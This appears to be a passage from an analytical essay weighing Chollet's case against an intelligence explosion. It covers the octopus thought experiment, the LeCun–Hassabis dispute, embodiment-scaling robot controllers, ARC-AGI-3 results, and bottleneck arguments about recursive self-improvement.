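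Chollet's definition of intelligence also suggests that failure would not rule out general intelligence. The brain would begin with misleading priors, and we would have to allow for those before judging how efficiently it learnt. By the same standard, an octopus hatchling that already behaves like an adult deserves little credit for intelligence, because most of its skill is inborn.

Chollet might answer that the kinds of priors overlap, as he says himself, and that infants need their reflexes to take control of their bodies. A brain that never controlled its body might never gather enough experience for its other priors to work on. But we would then learn nothing about how well the brain uses the experience it gets, because the body would have cut it off from experience. Failure would be more informative if the brain had years of clear feedback from the arms and still did not improve. That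 would suggest that its way of learning movements is narrow, although it might still learn other things well.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The same disagreement resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said humans are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his view that people feel their intelligence is general because they can grasp only the problems they can imagine. If he is right, people overlook their own gaps because the problems they cannot solve never occur to them.

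Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and can therefore learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it impressive that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess, even if they play it imperfectly.

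Hassabis's distinction answers the chess example, because someone can be poor at one game and still have broad abilities. His appeal to Turing machines is less convincing, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and people don't call it intelligent for that reason. Intelligence depends on which programs a system can find by learning, and how quickly.

LeCun and three co-authors pressed this point two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is not objectively good at chess, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They also consider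 Chollet's statement that human intelligence is general "in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms.

They propose that AI research aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure such a system by how fast it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, though they reject his view that researchers should use human intelligence as the benchmark. Such a system would be more general than any human in the ordinary sense of "general", so much of this dispute is about terminology.

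The remaining question is whether specialists will always beat generalists. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorem and add that a system with limited energy does better by spending it on fewer tasks. They think it highly unlikely that one AI could match the best specialists at both folding proteins and folding laundry. The energy argument works if the tasks have nothing in common. But if they share structure, as Goldblum and colleagues found across many datasets, learning one task can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, but note that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each. We can't tell from the theorem which effect will be larger for real tasks.

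Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, agree with LeCun that humans depend on a narrow range of conditions, and they list the deep sea among the places that would quickly defeat almost all our plans. But they still use the term general intelligence for the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. They think this ability varies in so many ways that nobody can place all minds on one scale without making arbitrary choices, so failure at a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence. It would be unfair, they write, to leave a server with a language model in the desert without power and then call the model incompetent. By the same reasoning, a human brain's failure in an octopus's body would not by itself show that the brain lacks general intelligence.

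## Would it limit what AI can become?

Chollet moved from the octopus to AI by comparing a mind to a factory. A faster conveyor belt does not raise the factory's output, because the workers and machines along it still take as long as before. Similarly, he wrote, nobody can raise a mind's intelligence without limit "merely by tuning its brain", because its body and environment have to develop with it.

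A faster conveyor belt is useless only if something else in the factory is already slower. Chollet thought this was true of people because their surroundings limit their intelligence more than their brains do. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* replied that, by this logic, a faster processor would do nothing for a computer until its owner also bought a better keyboard and mouse. A faster processor helps a great deal with a long calculation and hardly at all with typing a letter. The octopus case does not show whether designing AI is more like the calculation or the typing. It is about a brain that does not fit its body, while the factory comparison is about improving a brain that already works.

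### Three days or three decades

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience before it can turn general assumptions into skill at a specific problem, but he pointed out that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, he could not see why that would matter. Three days without control of its arms might kill an animal, but an AI in a laboratory would only start work a little later.

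His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program made by Google's DeepMind. The original AlphaGo had started from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero used no human games and became far better than any person after three days of playing against itself. It did this without the knowledge of Go that human players had built up over many generations, which is the sort of cultural inheritance Chollet thinks a mind depends on.

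However, Go is unusually easy to practise. The rules never change, each game has a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside itself. A program that designs drugs has to wait for cells to grow. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and more general problems, and said human civilisation had taught itself by a sort of self-play, since nobody else was there to teach it. The learning may be similar, but AlphaGo Zero needed only three days because simulated Go is fast.

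Yudkowsky also asked why arguments like Chollet's don't rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence depends on its body and surroundings too. Someone who judged the limits of intelligence by the cleverest chimpanzee would have wrongly concluded that primates could never reach the Moon.

Chollet could answer that human brains, hands, language and culture did develop together, as he says they must. The comparison is therefore consistent with his premise, but it shows that minds that develop this way can still go far beyond earlier ones. It is less useful for judging speed, because our ancestors took millions of years to pull ahead of the other apes, and an intelligence explosion would have to be much faster.

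### Controllers for unfamiliar bodies

Yudkowsky imagined a system called "MotorCortex Zero" that would practise on simulated bodies. Three days of practice might be enough for it to quickly learn to use any body of the same kind. Robotics researchers have since built systems like this. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated 1,012 simulated humanoid, four-legged and six-legged robots. They trained a single controller, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint movements, on 817 of them.

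Training the controller on more bodies improved its performance on robots it had never used. The gains levelled off at around 100 bodies for the four-legged and six-legged robots but continued for the humanoids, which are harder to balance. More practice on a small set of bodies soon stopped helping. The finished controller also worked on two real robots it had not trained on. It walked a four-legged robot over grass, cobblestones and gravel but was less successful with a humanoid in a laboratory.

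That controller received a technical description of each new robot. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) gave its controller no such description, so the controller had to infer its body by moving. It was trained on 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and its memory carries over from one fall to the next attempt. On ten simulated robots it had not been trained on, it covered an average of 96% of the distance to its goal, and 98% after five seconds of practice. Controllers trained for each robot covered 99%.

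The researchers also tested the controller on damaged and altered real robots. After they cut off one robot's lower legs, the controller at first only stepped in place, then switched to large thigh swings that moved the robot forward. When they made a robot stand on two legs without ankle motors, it fell on the first attempt and walked steadily on the third.

One of their comparisons directly tests the factory argument. They trained an older type of network with the same bodies, terrain and task, and it covered only 37% of the distance. The improvement to 96% therefore came entirely from a better "brain". Chollet denied only that such improvements could continue without limit, so one large gain does not refute him. The experiment by Ai and colleagues is more favourable to his view, because a wider range of bodies helped where extra practice on a few bodies did not.

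But the bodies in these experiments were computer files. Ai and colleagues needed about five days on 160 graphics processors to train a separate teacher for each body, and another week to train the shared controller from the teachers' examples. Chollet may be right that a mind needs new bodies and environments to improve, but this would seriously slow AI's progress only if those bodies and environments took a long time to produce.

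These controllers have clear limits. In *PolyMorph*, Oh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained one for robots with two, three or four legs and tested it on a 50-metre outdoor course. It completed all 40 trials with four-legged arrangements and three-legged ones it had trained on, and nine of ten on two legs. With a three-legged arrangement it had not trained on, it completed seven of ten, and in the other three a foot caught on branches or raised ground. Oh and colleagues report that the controller is reliable only within the range of bodies it trained on, and gets worse when the limb layout is very different.

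In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same for robot arms that pick up objects and open or close things. They generated about 800,000 usable arms and kept almost a fifth of them out of training. Their controller succeeded in 63.0% of trials with unfamiliar arms in unfamiliar scenes. When they used only an eighth of the arms for training, its success rate fell by 26.8 percentage points. They had discarded more than 99% of the arms their program first produced, because the arms collided with themselves or could not grasp anything, so even the unfamiliar arms were ones a competent controller could use.

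Fan and colleagues gave some of the same tasks to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials, or 54.8% when allowed twice as many steps, while their controller succeeded in 64.7% on those tasks. The model kept trying new approaches after it failed, a little like the people Yudkowsky imagined at a console. He expected deliberate reasoning to outperform the human motor cortex on a strange body. Here it did worse than a specialised controller, but that controller, unlike any human motor cortex, had practised on hundreds of thousands of strange bodies.

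All these robots have rigid parts connected by a few joints. The arms in *OmniAct* have six to eight directions of movement, while an octopus's arm can bend anywhere along its length. A controller trained on many boneless arms might learn to use a new one, but we can't tell from these experiments how much practice it would need.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's recent test measures reasoning rather than movement. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a set of simple video games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first sight.

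The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 20, the AI scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions gives almost no credit to a system that finds the solution by trying everything. The foundation also caps the credit for beating the human figure and gives later levels more weight.

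A player in one of these games is like the brain in Chollet's thought experiment, with unfamiliar controls and no instructions. However, the designers kept the controls easy, and the game waits for each move. The games also rely on knowledge people already have, which Chollet calls knowledge priors. The test therefore leaves out most of what would make an octopus's body difficult, and measures how well the player can work out an unfamiliar situation.

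At the launch, the four leading models the foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. In the standard setup, a model retains only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score from the adapted setup.

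ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which determine how much the model thinks before it acts. Four of them are shown here:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, better memory raised the same model's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. This is good evidence for Chollet's view that ability belongs to a whole system and not just to the "brain" inside it. It gives less support to his conclusion about AI, because the rest of the system was also software, which OpenAI's engineers could improve without waiting for a new body or a new culture.

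In the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

The games and robots are very different from a brain in a living body. Researchers can put a fallen robot back on its feet, and a game stays still while the player thinks. A brain on the sea floor would have to find food and avoid predators while it was still learning to move, and a serious mistake could kill it. The AI systems also had extensive training before their tests, whereas Chollet's brain is new. Their success is evidence about what machines can learn, but it doesn't test his prediction about the brain.

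### Chollet's later position

Chollet conceded in 2019 that AI might exceed humans in scope or learning efficiency, so he no longer claimed, if he ever had, that intelligence must stop near the human level. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, goes further on the economic effects, predicting that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

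The same paper expresses more doubt about AI that makes discoveries by itself. It describes the reasoning models of early 2026 as "bottlenecked by human intelligence", because they worked well only where they had enough knowledge of a subject and a reliable way to check their answers. It also says that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations are "well outside our reach". Astra's results make the first judgement look dated, at least for small games with fixed rules.

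Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's account of those results before publication. In it, ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but not artificial general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds and the real world is open-ended. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement, which suggests that the foundation takes the possibility seriously, though it does not mean that Chollet now expects an intelligence explosion.

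### Bottlenecks

Chollet's last argument in the essay was that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. As science grows, for example, researchers need longer training and have more trouble coordinating their work. One LessWrong commenter thought this was the essay's only valid argument and added that the economist Robin Hanson had made it years before.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this effect. If a share *p* of a job becomes *k* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

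1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in a research project a thousand times faster, but the other 10% consists of experiments that take as long as before. The whole project then goes only about ten times faster.

Yudkowsky accepted that bottlenecks exist. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, AI might progress only 50 times faster. By the formula, about 2% of the work would still go at its old speed. But the acceleration would still be dramatic. He added that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when it needed more than medieval farmers could supply.

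Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He cited William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose life turned out rather sadly, as an example of great intelligence without great influence. But Barak thought that simulating a population of average people, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate science, mainly through better tools. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. This is close to Chollet's picture of a civilisation improving itself, except that Chollet thinks the progress is linear. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about the recent pace of science, but he blamed that pace on human bureaucracies, which an AI might not need.

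Whether self-improvement becomes an explosion depends on how hard each step is compared with how much the previous steps help. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and every later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Even an endless series of doublings would then take only 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so ability would shoot up until it reached some physical limit. If every doubling instead takes 120% as long as the one before, AI keeps improving, but the doublings come more and more slowly. The person who started the LessWrong discussion took the second possibility from Chollet's essay, that each upgrade might require more intelligence than the last one added.

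In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam published an essay sceptical of recursive self-improvement, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, on the blog Noahpinion. Six weeks later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published relevant evidence, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty".

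Chollet was therefore too pessimistic if he meant that AI would not noticeably speed up its own development. But the figures also suggest that bottlenecks exist. Anthropic had said in May that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems. If AI research consisted only of writing code, and AI did 80% of it instantly, progress would be five times faster, not twice as fast. The comparison is rough because a share of the code is not the same as a share of the working time, and people still have to check the AI's code.

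Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. At Anthropic it includes engineers and computers as well as Claude, so the process is still closer to Chollet's improving civilisation than to a seed AI working alone. A single estimate of a twofold speed-up fits both the 80% and the 120% case. To tell them apart, METR would have to measure the speed-up over several generations of models and see whether it keeps growing.
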